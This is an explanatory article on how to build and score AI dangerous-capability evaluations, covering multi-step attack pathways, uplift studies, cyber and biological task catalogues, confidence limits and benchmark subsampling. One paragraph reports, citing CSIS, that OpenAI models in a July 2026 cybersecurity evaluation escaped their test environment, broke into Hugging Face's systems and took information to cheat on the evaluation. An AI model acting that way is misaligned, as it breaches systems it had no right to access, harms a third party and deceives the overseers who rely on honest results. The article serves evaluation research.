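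Anterola and colleagues report results from a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into completely. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview, both from April 2026, each completed 22 steps on average, but GPT-5.5 finished the whole attack in two of ten runs and Mythos Preview in six of ten. The average number of steps therefore doesn't determine the completion rate. With so few runs, the difference between the models could be due to chance, and an earlier evaluation of Mythos Preview counted only three completions in ten.

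Success on this test also rises with the limit on how much text a model may process. Raising the limit tenfold improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. Evaluators should publish the limit with the result, since a model that never finishes under one limit may finish under a higher one.

Weighting steps by importance doesn't solve the problem of averaging. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a trial in which novices planned a biological attack with the help of a model. Graders marked each plan against 14 pass-or-fail indicators, weighted by importance to overall success. Under a points system like this, a plan can pass 13 indicators and score well even if failing the other one makes it useless. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, avoid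 this by asking experts to rate the accuracy, completeness and chance of success of each step, then separately estimate the chance that the whole plan would work.

### When a person supplies the missing step

The product can also make a model look too safe. A success rate of 9% describes the model working alone, but an attacker may be able to do the step that the model can't. The table shows invented cases in which the model or the attacker does each step, whichever is better at it.

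| Who attempts the pathway | Each of steps 1 to 3 | Step 4 | Whole pathway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 95% | 10% | 9% |
| Novice alone | 20% | 5% | 0.04% |
| Novice with the model | 95% | 10% | 9% |
| Specialist in step 4, alone | 20% | 95% | 0.8% |
| Specialist with the model | 95% | 95% | 81% |

The model raises the novice's chance by 9 percentage points and the specialist's by 80, so a test with novices alone would miss most of the danger. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) that another model can also fill the gap. If a second model succeeded 10% of the time on the first step and 95% on the others, each model alone would complete the pathway 9% of the time, but a person who used both could complete it 81% of the time.

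*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares an attacker's resources to a ladder that already has some rungs, such as money, expertise or access to a laboratory. AI adds some of the missing rungs. The important number is how many rungs are still missing afterwards, so evaluators have to specify which attacker they mean. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends reporting results separately for different groups of users. Members of an organized group can pool their skills, for example, while insiders can bypass checks that would stop an outsider. A state programme may gain little in relative terms because it is already capable, but even a small improvement could have serious consequences.

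Evaluators measure this contribution as uplift, or how much more people can do with a model than with other tools, such as a search engine. Uplift can differ greatly between steps. In one study that CSIS cites, non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol as non-experts with only the internet. But in a laboratory trial with 153 participants, models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed a series of practical steps. Newer models might help more, but the contrast is a good reason to test written plans and practical work separately, because better plans may not lead to more completed work.

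### Google DeepMind's basket of attacks

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, describe how Google DeepMind chooses cybersecurity tests. They start from the idea that AI is dangerous mainly because it makes attacks cheaper. Economists measure inflation by tracking the price of a basket of typical goods, and the researchers propose tracking the cost of a basket of typical attacks. Their method has four stages:

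1. **Fill the basket.** They analysed more than 12,000 observed attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with records of past incidents. They chose seven kinds of attack by how common they are, how much harm they do, and how much AI could help. These include phishing, which tricks people with fake messages, and zero-day attacks, which exploit flaws unknown to the software's maker.
2. **Find the bottlenecks.** They divided attacks into stages, from researching the target to achieving the attacker's final aim. A bottleneck is a stage that costs attackers a lot of time, effort or expertise. To find these, the researchers used detailed records of real attacks and asked experts to estimate the relative cost of each stage in historical cases.
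3. **Choose tests for the bottlenecks.** They took 50 challenges from a private library, each of which tests at least one bottleneck skill. In most challenges of this kind, the model has to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text.
4. **Run the tests and estimate the savings.** The aim is a score for how much a model could reduce the cost of attacks.

Bottlenecks matter because automating a short stage saves little time. Suppose an attack takes 100 hours, with 90 spent finding a flaw and 10 writing messages. Halving the writing time saves 5 hours, while halving the search time saves 45. If builders sampled tasks in proportion to how often attackers use AI for each stage, they might end up with mostly message-writing tasks.

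The researchers tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, now an old model, and it solved 11 of the 50 challenges (22%). Its success rate varied widely by skill: 40% for avoiding detection and attribution, 30% for developing malicious software, 11% for gathering information and 6% for exploiting flaws. The overall rate alone would have hidden the model's relative strength in avoiding detection, a skill that the researchers say most evaluations neglect.

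These rates are very imprecise. They are consistent with groups of 15, 10, 9 and 16 challenges, so the model apparently solved one of nine information-gathering challenges. Its true success rate on such challenges could be from 0.3% to 48%. The groups are large enough to reveal an obvious strength but too small to show that a skill is missing.

The basket also gives too little weight to attacks that nobody has tried or detected. Part of the data comes from known hacking groups' use of Google's Gemini models, which leaves out attackers who used other models or escaped notice. More importantly, an attack may be rare because it is too expensive, and AI could make it cheaper. The researchers partly correct for this by considering how much AI could help, but they can only include attacks they know about.

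In July 2026, according to CSIS, OpenAI models undergoing an internal cybersecurity evaluation escaped from their isolated test environment, broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, and obtained information that helped them cheat on the evaluation. No human attacker planned this, so a basket based on people's attempts to misuse AI would not have included it. It would be sensible to reserve a fixed share of the tests for pathways that experts consider possible but have never seen.

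Evaluators can also choose the wrong bottlenecks. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a model may fail a test of one supposed bottleneck but still help attackers in ways nobody tested. Bottlenecks also change. Once AI makes one stage easy, another becomes the main obstacle. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months, so a list of bottlenecks can go out of date quickly. Rodriguez and colleagues plan to keep updating their list.

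### How biological catalogues are organized

Biology has fewer past attacks to learn from, so experts have to work out attack pathways mainly by reasoning. Ackerman and colleagues did this for one class of biological threat. Ten specialists helped divide the process into 9 categories and 27 elements, then listed 117 activities within them. Seven specialists and eight non-specialists wrote 2,991 questions that an attacker might ask. The researchers removed questions that were unclear, repetitive, too general or easy to answer without AI, which left 1,361.

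The specialists labelled each activity as essential or merely helpful, and recorded whether it was relevant to every attack or only some. These labels matter more for scoring than the number of questions does, because failure on an essential activity can block a pathway, while failure on a helpful one only makes success less likely. The catalogue also includes non-biological work, such as planning and avoiding detection, which a list based on biology courses would leave out. The researchers call it a schema instead of a chain because real attempts can loop back or take different routes, so a simple product of success rates is only an approximation.

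Weighting every question equally would produce an arbitrary balance. The largest category has 279 questions and the smallest has 30, so the largest would count about nine times as much. Part of the difference arises because the researchers assigned five question-writers to the activities that the specialists expected AI to affect most, and at least three to the others. That is a reasonable way to find useful questions, but the number of questions in a category doesn't measure its importance.

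In *BioVeil MATRIX*, Provatas, Self and colleagues (2026) object that this framework lacks a scale for how far a model's help has progressed towards real misuse. Their own catalogue of 10 broad tactics and 22 techniques describes what an AI system does instead of what an attacker needs. They score responses from 0, for a refusal, to 3, for help with an organized workflow. Cataloguing the attacker's activities is more useful for finding bottlenecks, while cataloguing the AI system's behaviour is more useful for designing safeguards.

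*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) sets out seven principles for testing AI agents on biology. The two that concern sampling are that tasks should cover diverse abilities and that together they should represent the steps of a pathway to harm. These aims can conflict when the budget is small, since one pathway may need several tests of similar skills. ABC-Bench has only three tasks, each with up to ten variations, and the paper acknowledges that they do not cover every step.

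Results differed greatly across just three tasks. All the tested models beat the median human expert on each task, but they did worst on the one with no published method to follow. Three of the eight models refused every attempt at that task. A refusal shows that a safeguard worked, but the model may still have the ability, and an attacker might get around the safeguard. For this reason, the Frontier Model Forum describes testing versions of models with fewer safety restrictions. If developers can't provide such a version, evaluators should report refusals as missing results, not failures.

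*DRYLAB-Bench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes its eight risk categories from international agreements, health guidance and government policy. Experts designed scenarios in each category, but kept only those for which good laboratory measurements already existed. This made scoring objective and safe, because nobody had to produce anything dangerous. But it left between one and six scenarios per category, 30 in all. Each scenario has equal weight, so the largest categories have 20% of the total each and the smallest has about 3%, mostly because of which experiments other scientists had already done.

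### Separate results and minimum numbers

Evaluators need to report results separately for each harm domain because a strong ability in one is dangerous even if the model is weak in the others. If a model solved 15 of 30 dangerous cybersecurity tasks and none of 90 tasks in three other domains, its average across all 120 tasks would be only 12.5%.

Gupta and colleagues found a difference of this kind when they tested all four CBRN weapon domains (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). Non-experts with some basic education in the relevant science wrote attack plans. Some used public tools, some used a model, and some wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model's help. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. They sometimes rated the model's instructions as highly as an expert's across the domains, but Gupta and colleagues confirmed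 a material improvement over public tools only for radiological plans. A single combined result would have either hidden that improvement or wrongly suggested that it applied to all four domains.

A separate result also needs enough tasks behind it. If a model's true success rate is r, the chance that it fails n independent tasks in a row is (1 − r)<sup>n</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that n failures still allow at 95% confidence:

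r = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>, or roughly 3/n for large n.

| Independent tasks, all failed | Highest success rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Thirty failures are consistent with a success rate of nearly 10%. An attacker who could try the same kind of task many times would find that rate very useful. The smallest category in DRYLAB-Bench has one scenario, so failing it would provide almost no evidence that a model lacks the ability.

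The tasks also have to be independent. If the 30 tasks were six families of five near-copies each, and a model always solved or failed a whole family, they would count as only six tasks and the limit would be 39%.

Anterola and colleagues list a success rate below 5% for some models that completed none of ten network attacks. Ten failures in ten runs are consistent with a rate as high as 26%, so the 5% figure is a guess rather than a statistical limit. They also propose stricter safeguards once the lower end of the exact confidence interval for a model's completion rate is above zero. For two successes in ten runs, the interval is about 3% to 56%. They want to keep the decision from depending on one lucky run, but a single success already puts the lower end above zero, so their rule would tighten safeguards after any completed attack. That is sensible for a dangerous capability, provided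 someone checks that the success was real.

Small human trials are even harder to interpret. The Beam trial compared Beam with another model, Kimi K3, in 20 participants. The difference was not statistically significant, and the report concludes that neither model materially helps novices. The evidence is too weak for that conclusion, because a trial of this size could easily miss a large effect. With ten people in each group, even two successes in one group and six in the other would not be a significant difference.

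Testing many domains further raises the minimum number of tasks needed in each. Suppose a model has a true success rate of 10% in each of nine domains. With 30 tasks per domain, the chance that at least one domain shows no successes is 32%. With 50 tasks per domain, the chance falls to about 5%. That requires 450 tasks, which is feasible for automatic tests but not for laboratory trials. Proportional allocation would leave the smallest domains far short of 50 tasks, so each domain should have a fixed minimum.

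Developers can limit the cost by testing in stages. The Frontier Model Forum describes a sequence that starts with cheap comparisons between a new model and one that developers already consider safe enough. If the results are inconclusive, they test whether the new model can get past the bottlenecks in the pathway to harm. If it gets past all of them, they simulate a large part of the pathway. Testing in stages doesn't neglect any domain as long as the cheap tests cover every domain and developers move to the next stage when in doubt.

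### Severity or equal attention?

Evaluators could give each domain a weight based on the harm it might cause. Safety standards support this approach, since they define risk by the probability and severity of harm to people, as Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, explain. Anterola and colleagues express the expected harm of a pathway as

attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success.

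Suppose attackers attempt some kind of cyberattack 1,000 times a year, 10% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The expected harm is $100 million a year. A far more destructive attack might be attempted once every ten years, with a 1% chance of success and a cost of $100 billion, which also comes to $100 million a year. The two domains would have equal weight. But if the rarer attack were really attempted once a year, its domain would deserve ten times as much weight, and nobody could learn the true rate from experience in time.

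Even the harm from common crimes is hard to estimate. Anterola and colleagues cite an estimate that cybercrime causes $500 billion in damage worldwide each year, with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 were $16.6 billion, about one-thirtieth of the central estimate. The researchers treat the FBI figure as a lower bound because it covers only reported losses. For biology, they decided the evidence was too limited to support any numerical threshold.

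Expert judgement can fill part of the gap. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, describes dangerous capabilities as low-probability but high-impact risks. Experts can probably agree that some pathways deserve more attention than others, but they are much less likely to be able to justify giving one domain exactly four times the weight of another, because hardly any comparable events have happened.

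Evaluators could avoid these estimates by giving each domain equal attention, but that would treat a pathway to thousands of deaths the same as one to moderate financial losses. As with any equal weighting, the result would also depend on how evaluators divide the domains.

Setting a minimum level of severity is a good compromise. Gupta and colleagues included only scenarios intended to cause at least 100 casualties. California and New York laws similarly set the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Every pathway above the minimum would get enough tasks to detect a worrying success rate. Evaluators could then use the remaining budget for the pathways with the worst possible outcomes or the least certain results.

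Severity would then determine how much testing a domain gets, but not how much weight its score carries. The scores don't need to be combined into a total, because the decision about safeguards should depend on whether any pathway crosses its own threshold.

### Which domains get the most testing?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that most developers' safety frameworks concentrate on CBRN weapons, advanced cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour. Only a minority cover other harms, such as large-scale discrimination or child sexual exploitation. Several developers added sections on manipulation, misalignment and autonomous replication in 2025. Including a risk in a framework doesn't guarantee a good test for it, and developers may still test for risks that their frameworks omit. Anterola and colleagues report that Anthropic dropped its undecided cyber threshold in February 2026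 but continued to evaluate cyber capabilities.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compared nine companies in July. Its reviewers placed OpenAI first in risk assessment, partly because its set of evaluations was broader. They criticized xAI for publishing no data on whether its models could carry out AI research and development. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral received failing grades for risk assessment. The grades also reflect matters such as outside review, so they don't measure coverage alone, but they suggest that differences between companies are at least as large as differences between domains.

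Testing is also uneven within CBRN. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes one developer that used multiple-choice tests for biology and chemistry. For radiological and nuclear risks, it lists experts' qualitative assessment of open-ended answers. Ease of marking seems to affect the choice of tests here too. Gupta and colleagues note that early research on uplift focused on biology. That research therefore mostly ignored the only domain in which they confirmed a material improvement.

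### Publishing the catalogue without the contents

Outsiders can find a missing pathway only if they can see the catalogue, but a detailed catalogue could guide an attacker. Ackerman and colleagues published their categories and elements, which they consider too general to add to public information. They restrict the ordered list of 117 activities to vetted users because it could serve as a blueprint. Provatas and colleagues likewise publish their tactics and techniques but not their exact prompts.

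Developers also divide tests by sensitivity. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) sorts its biology and chemistry tests into three levels: public tests, private tests of skills with both beneficial and harmful uses, and private tests closely related to dangerous work. It states that the tests do not cover every relevant capability.

Secrecy makes it hard for readers to judge the quality and difficulty of the tests. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found that developers' reports were generally weak on examples of test material and on exact testing conditions. Publishing harmless sample questions of similar difficulty would help with the first problem. Developers can usually publish the testing conditions, such as the time limit, available tools and treatment of refusals, without revealing dangerous content.

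Builders can also publish the upper levels of the catalogue, the rule for choosing tasks, the number of independent tasks in each domain, and the highest success rate consistent with the results. Independent specialists with security clearance could check the hidden tasks against the published categories. If builders also published a cryptographic fingerprint of the full list before testing, the specialists could confirm that nobody had changed the list afterwards, for example by removing tasks a model solved. The fingerprint would reveal nothing about the tasks.

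## How few tasks are enough?

Requiring a minimum number of tasks in every domain makes a suite larger and more expensive to run. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* reports that evaluating eight models on 6,627 agent tasks cost more than $300,000. Developers who track a model's progress during training have to repeat an evaluation many times. Evaluators therefore look for a small subset of tasks that predicts the score on the full suite.

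A subset can predict the total well and still be badly unbalanced. In the four-domain example, suppose past models' scores in all four domains rose and fell together. An evaluator could then predict the weighted total from software tasks alone, and might correctly get 53% for the model. If the developer later raised the model's success rate in law from 40% to 80%, the true total would be 63%, but the prediction would still be 53%.

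### Choosing tasks from past models' results

Most methods start from a table of which past models solved which questions. Bean, Seedat and colleagues (2025), in *Scales++*, describe the usual steps:

1. Run many models on every question.
2. Represent each question by its pattern of passes and failures, or by the difficulty and discrimination that item response theory derives from that pattern.
3. Group questions with similar patterns.
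4. Keep the question closest to the centre of each group.
5. Test the new model on these questions and weight each result by the size of its group.

If a group contains 300 of 1,000 questions, the question that represents it counts for 30% of the predicted score. *tinyBenchmarks* (2024) reports that a method like this needed 100 questions to predict MMLU scores, while random sampling would need more than 400 for the same accuracy.

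Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, treat the problem as ordinary statistical prediction. Their method adds one question at a time, each time choosing the question with the highest ratio of relevance to redundancy:

I(question, total score) / average I(question, questions already chosen).

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much we can learn about one result from another. A regression then predicts the full score from the chosen questions. With results from 30 past models and 5% of the questions, this method predicted scores more accurately than the older ones. Part of the gain came from the regression, since replacing the weighted average with a regression also improved an older method's predictions.

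The ratio has no term for a task's domain, so a legal question gets a low ratio if its results closely match those of a software question already in the subset, even when law has a quarter of the importance weight.

### Choosing tasks by the abilities they demand

Scales++ doesn't need past results. GPT-4o rates each question from 0 to 5 on 16 scales taken from ADeLe, such as logical reasoning and knowledge of social sciences. The method compresses the 16 ratings into three numbers, groups similar questions, and keeps one question per group. The final score combines two predictions. The first is the model's average result on the kept questions, weighted by group size. The second fits a curve for each scale that links the level of demand to the model's success, then predicts results on the untested questions. On six benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, the method predicted full scores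 from 0.5% of the questions with an average error of 2.9 percentage points.

Bean and colleagues put the setup cost at less than one eighteenth of that of tinyBenchmarks, which used results from 319 models. They write the total number of calls to a language model as

km + ℓN,

where k is the size of the subset, m the number of models to test, N the number of questions, and ℓ the number of calls per question during setup. Testing every model on every question takes mN calls. For a small subset, the method therefore saves money only if m is greater than about ℓ. That means at least 17 models for Scales++, but more than 300 for tinyBenchmarks if nobody has already published the past results.

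Grouping tasks by their demands makes the subset less likely to miss a whole ability. But weighting by group size reproduces the mix of the original pool, so if 70% of the pool is software tasks, software would still dominate the score. Builders should apply the method within each domain, then combine the domain scores using the importance weights.

### Choosing the next task during the test

In adaptive testing, each question depends on the model's earlier answers. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, collected the results of 65 models on 109,564 questions in 163 sets, such as the questions on one MMLU subject. Their method works as follows:

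1. Use the results of 55 models to estimate what each question requires, in terms of one general ability and several narrower ones.
2. Assume at first that a new model has the average abilities of past models.
3. Ask the question that should reduce the uncertainty of the predictions most.
4. Update the ability estimates after the answer, then choose the next question.
5. Predict the model's score on question sets it has never attempted.

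After 16 questions, the average error on 112 unseen sets was below 7 percentage points. With 128 questions it was still between 5 and 6 points, so most of the error probably comes from differences between the sets that the estimated abilities don't capture. This average error is acceptable for a rough overall picture, but the error on an individual set could be much larger.

Some questions also take many more tokens, the units of text that models process, than others. A question about faulty tables in one benchmark took 60 times as many as one about world religions in MMLU. When the researchers divided each question's expected information by its expected length, the number of tokens needed to reach a 7-point error fell from 141,000 to 22,000. The same rule could unbalance a suite for agents, because a management task 60 times as long as a short question would have to be 60 times as informative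 to have the same chance of selection.

ACE, the system that generates its own catalogue of capabilities, uses a similar approach to choose which capabilities to test. In *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models*, Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli (2025) convert each capability's description into a point on a map, with related capabilities close together. They test two capabilities at random, then fit a smooth surface that predicts the score at every other point and the uncertainty of each prediction. They then repeatedly test the capability that would most reduce the average uncertainty across the map. In an experiment with 78 mathematical capabilities, they chose tests from one half and checked the predictions on the other. Uncertainty fell faster than when they tested the most uncertain capability each time. The later version of ACE, with 433 capabilities, came within 0.01 of exhaustive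 evaluation after testing fewer than half of them.

The method relies on capabilities with similar descriptions having similar scores. That is plausible for branches of algebra, but Lin and Lin found no clear link between descriptions and scores across more varied tasks once they controlled for general ability. A smooth surface would also hide an isolated weakness in an untested capability.

### Do new models fail in the same way as old ones?

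Methods based on past results assume that a new model will find the same questions hard as earlier models did. Some evidence supports this over short periods. *tinyBenchmarks* checked its predictions on about three months of newer models for MMLU and six months for AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended answers, and the errors hardly changed. The adaptive method of Krumdick and colleagues has had an easier test, because they divided the models at random, so the new models were no stronger on average than the old ones, and they left reasoning models out of the main analysis.

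*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* cites research in which predictions from subsets of tasks became less accurate for stronger models.

One likely reason is that questions that no past model has solved have identical results, whether they are slightly too hard or far too hard. Suppose a benchmark of 1,000 questions has 100 of these, and a new model solves 40 of them. Those 40 should add 4 percentage points to its score, but a method that keeps one question to represent all 100 will add either 0 or 10. Evaluators can guard against such errors by also testing the model on a random sample of questions, measuring the average error of the predictions on that sample, and correcting the score by that amount. The corrected score is right on average even if the predictions are poor.

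*Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) describes a nearly random method, BestRand, that uses results from only five models. It performed about as well as the best alternatives, even when those had results from hundreds or thousands of models. It did worse when all five models had low scores than when they covered the whole range. These findings support a simpler default, which is to draw tasks at random within each domain and use past results only to correct the estimate.

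### Harbor-Index

The builders of Harbor-Index wanted a small set of hard, varied and sound tasks, not a prediction of the full score. They started with the 6,627 tasks, which came from 54 benchmarks, and narrowed them down in stages:

| Stage | Tasks left |
|---|---|
| Starting pool | 6,627 |
| Three leading models succeed on at most 33% of 18 attempts in total | 1,311 |
| A language model checks that the difficulty is genuine and the marking matches the instructions | 307 |
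| Human reviewers check the tasks, and a senior panel selects for difficulty, diversity and insight | 100 |
| Reviewers repair faulty tasks and drop those that remain broken or become too easy | 82 |

The final tasks come from 29 of the original 54 benchmarks. A full run costs between $4 and $293, depending on the model and its harness (the software that gives the model tools and carries out its actions). The best result in the paper was 28.0%, for GPT-5.5, which is no longer a leading model.

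That percentage doesn't estimate success on the original pool, because the first filter removed every task the leading models could usually do. The filter also affects comparisons, because some tasks are in the set partly because Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the three models used in the filter, was unlucky on them, which isn't true of GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5's 7-point lead over Claude Opus 4.8 is a difference of six tasks out of 82, which could easily be chance.

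The researchers also examined how scores varied across 16 combinations of model and harness in the larger evaluation. A single component, meaning one pattern of differences between the combinations, explained 67.1% of the variation between benchmark scores but only 32.0% of the variation between individual tasks. Averaging explains much of the gap. A result on one task depends partly on general ability and partly on the details of that task, and the details tend to cancel out over many tasks. If general ability accounts for a share g of the variation on single tasks and everything else is independent, its share in an average of t tasks is

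g / (g + (1 − g)/t).

With g = 0.32 and ten tasks, that is 82%. The actual figure is lower, presumably because tasks in the same benchmark share features that averaging doesn't remove. The harness also matters, since a second component separated the companies' own harnesses from a shared one. As with BigCodeBench, some of the remaining variation between tasks is luck.

Very small subsets may be less adequate than the benchmark-level figure suggests. Three tasks per benchmark reproduced the ranking of the 16 combinations with an average correlation of 0.92. But the researchers chose the tasks whose results best matched the full benchmark for those same 16 combinations, so the correlation would probably be lower for new models. With three tasks, the correlation was only 0.75 for CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark with varied tasks, and even ten tasks reached only 0.82 on the Berkeley Function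 Calling Leaderboard.

### Keeping a minimum in every branch

Builders can stop a domain from disappearing by setting a minimum for each branch of the catalogue before they remove anything. Sahu, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Who Belongs in the Eval Set?*, describe such a system at Microsoft. It maintains a regression set, which is a set of tests that developers repeat before each release to check that nothing has stopped working. Customers keep supplying new tests, but the set has to stay small. The system uses a catalogue of about 30 capabilities and five main rules:

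1. Software labels each new test with the capabilities it uses and scores how thoroughly it tests each one, from 0 to 1.
2. The system rejects near-copies of existing tests.
3. A new test can enter if it covers a neglected capability, tests one clearly better than any existing test, or combines capabilities in a new way.
4. Nobody can remove the best test of a capability if it scores above a set level, and every capability must keep a minimum number of good tests.
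5. The system only suggests removals, and a person has to confirm them.

The paper gives no figures on how well the system works, and its worked example violates a quality rule. The example treats a new test as filling a gap in structured output, such as bulleted lists, although the test scores 0.45 on that capability, below the 0.50 minimum for good coverage.

A capability suite needs two changes to these rules. Builders should choose tasks at random within each branch, because the most thorough tests may be unusually hard. They should also apply the importance weights afterwards, because a minimum number of tasks preserves coverage but doesn't keep the domains in proportion. Suppose they cut the four-domain suite from 200 tasks to 40, with at least five per domain. They could keep 5 software, 19 management, 6 science and 10 legal tasks, and weight the domain scores at the usual 10%, 50%,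 15% and 25%. The total score would still be right on average, but its standard error would rise from 3.4 to 7.7 points.

### When a small suite is enough

Whether 40 tasks are enough depends on how far apart the models' overall success rates are. The table gives the approximate chance that a random set of questions ranks two models correctly when they get different results (one succeeds and the other fails) on 30% of all questions.

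| Questions | Models 15 points apart | Models 3.5 points apart |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 58% |
| 50 | 98% | 67% |
| 250 | Over 99% | 84% |
| 660 | Over 99% | 95% |

Studies of real benchmarks show a similar pattern. *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023) found that a minimal number of examples could sort models into groups of about two to five, while even the full benchmark often couldn't separate models ranked next to each other. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) found that no selection method could consistently rank models 3.5 points apart on MMLU-Pro with only ten questions. Ranking similar models often required as many as 250 questions, and at that size random sampling did about as well as the other selection methods. A small suite can therefore show that a new model is much better than an old one, but usually not which of two similar models is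 better.

For ranking agents, it helps more to spread the tasks widely than to add more of the same kind. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed nine benchmarks and measured reliability as the share of variation in models' measured performance that reflects lasting differences between them. For a fixed number of harnesses, their formula has the form

reliability = M / (M + H + B/b + T/n).

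M is the variation from lasting differences between models. H, B and T are the variation from models suiting particular harnesses, benchmarks and tasks, b is the number of benchmarks, and n is the total number of tasks. Adding tasks from one benchmark reduces only the last term. Even unlimited tasks from a single benchmark would raise reliability by at most about 0.10. Keeping the number of tasks the same but spreading them over all nine benchmarks would raise it from 0.44 to 0.75. Using about 14 tasks per benchmark would give a reliability of 0.71 and cut the cost from more than $47,000 to about $8,100.

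These figures apply only to rankings. Hardy and colleagues found that scores were much less reliable on every benchmark. Fourteen tasks are also too few to measure performance in a single domain precisely, because a success rate of 50% would have a margin of error of about 26 points. Evaluators who want to know whether a model is good enough at legal work need many more legal tasks, even if the small suite ranks models well overall.

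Measuring rare failures requires the most tasks. In a note from January 2026, METR estimates that measuring time horizons at 99% reliability would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths. With 30 tasks, a model that succeeds 97% of the time has a 40% chance of making no mistakes, so it could easily be mistaken for one that succeeds 99% of the time. With 300 tasks, that chance is about one in 10,000. Six length bands would need 1,800 tasks, while METR's original set had about 170. Diversity matters because a narrow set might leave out the kind of task on which the model fails.

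Nearly all of those tasks would also have to be sound. If 2% were broken, even a perfect model would score 98%, and every model's time horizon at 99% reliability would appear to be zero. In the human review for Harbor-Index, about a third of the hardest candidate tasks turned out to be broken.

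## How far do the results depend on the weights and the tasks chosen?

Two careful builders who start from the same catalogue will still choose somewhat different tasks and weights. If their suites give different results about which model is best or how fast models are improving, those choices are the cause. Researchers can measure this effect by recalculating the results with many alternative sets of tasks and weights.

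### Ten thousand sets of weights

Sha and Zhao varied the weights on the Open LLM Leaderboard v2, which averages six benchmarks. They drew 10,000 random sets of weights and counted how often the top model among 4,576 changed. When every way of dividing the weight among the benchmarks was equally likely, the model that leads under equal weights lost first place in 38% of draws, and 23 different models came first at least once. They also tried draws closer to equal weights and draws further from them.

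| How the random weights behave | Typical distance of a weight from 16.7% | Draws in which the leader changes |
|---|---|---|
| Close to equal | 5 points | 12% |
| Fairly close to equal | 7 points | 19% |
| Every division equally likely | 14 points | 38% |
| Most of the weight on one or two benchmarks | 29 points | 63% |

The model that ranked first under equal weights ranked only 441st on MATH, so it led because it did well across the six benchmarks overall.

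Sha and Zhao conclude that the choice of benchmarks affects the ranking more than the choice of weights. Keeping only four of the six benchmarks reversed the order of about 3% to 12% of model pairs, depending on which four were kept. They don't give the same figure for random weights, so the comparison is hard to check. Dropping two benchmarks is also equivalent to giving them zero weight, so the two choices overlap. A more important limit is that the six benchmarks include no management or legal work, so no weighting of them could cover it.

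The leaderboard's models are all open and now old, and many are variants of the same few base models, which probably makes first place easier to lose. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on current leading models, but several newer benchmarks include smaller checks. *StoreBench* (2026), which tests agents that run an online shop, gives business results a weight of 70%, reliability 20% and continuity 10%. Its ranking of seven recent models stayed the same when only business results counted. With reliability at 40% and business results at 50%, only the fifth and sixth models swapped places.

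The published totals explain why the ranking changed so little. The top four models come in the same order on business results and on reliability, and all seven score close to 100% on continuity, so hardly any weights could reorder the top four. The scores changed much more. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the leader, scored from 61% to 75% depending on the weights.

*DashArena* (2026), a test of building data dashboards, gives a similar result for eight models. Weighting every topic equally swapped only two models, whose margins of error overlapped. Leaving out any one topic reversed the order of at most two of the 28 pairs of models. Cutting the suite from 120 tasks to a random 25 reversed more, about 10% of pairs on average. *Automated Logging Is Language-Sensitive* (2026) tried 512 sets of weights that kept its components in the same order of importance, and its main conclusions about programming languages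 held in all of them. But each of these benchmarks covers one kind of work, so they are weak evidence about a suite that spans law, software and management.

The method of combining scores can matter more than the weights. When Lin and Lin predicted withheld rankings from developers' incomplete scores, the choice of weights hardly affected the results. But a method that filled each gap with an average reached a correlation of 0.65, while the best method that used only the reported scores reached 0.82.

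Test settings can matter even more. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (2026) gave 12 models the same questions under 26 configurations of the testing software. Four models came first under at least one configuration, including one that came 11th under the standard configuration. Another model's score ranged from 31% to 89% across configurations. When 100 randomly chosen questions replaced the full benchmark, the number of models that could come first rose from four to an average of about five.

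### How METR's estimates changed with its tasks

A change of tasks can also alter the apparent speed of progress. To estimate a model's time horizon, here the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, METR fits a curve to the model's results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t))).

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the time horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%.

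In January 2026, METR added 73 tasks to its suite, removed 15 and revised 53. It then re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models.

| | Old suite | New suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 | +34% |
| Tasks of eight hours or more | 14 | 31 | +121% |
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
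| GPT-5 | 2 h 18 min | 3 h 34 min | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 5 h 20 min | +11% |
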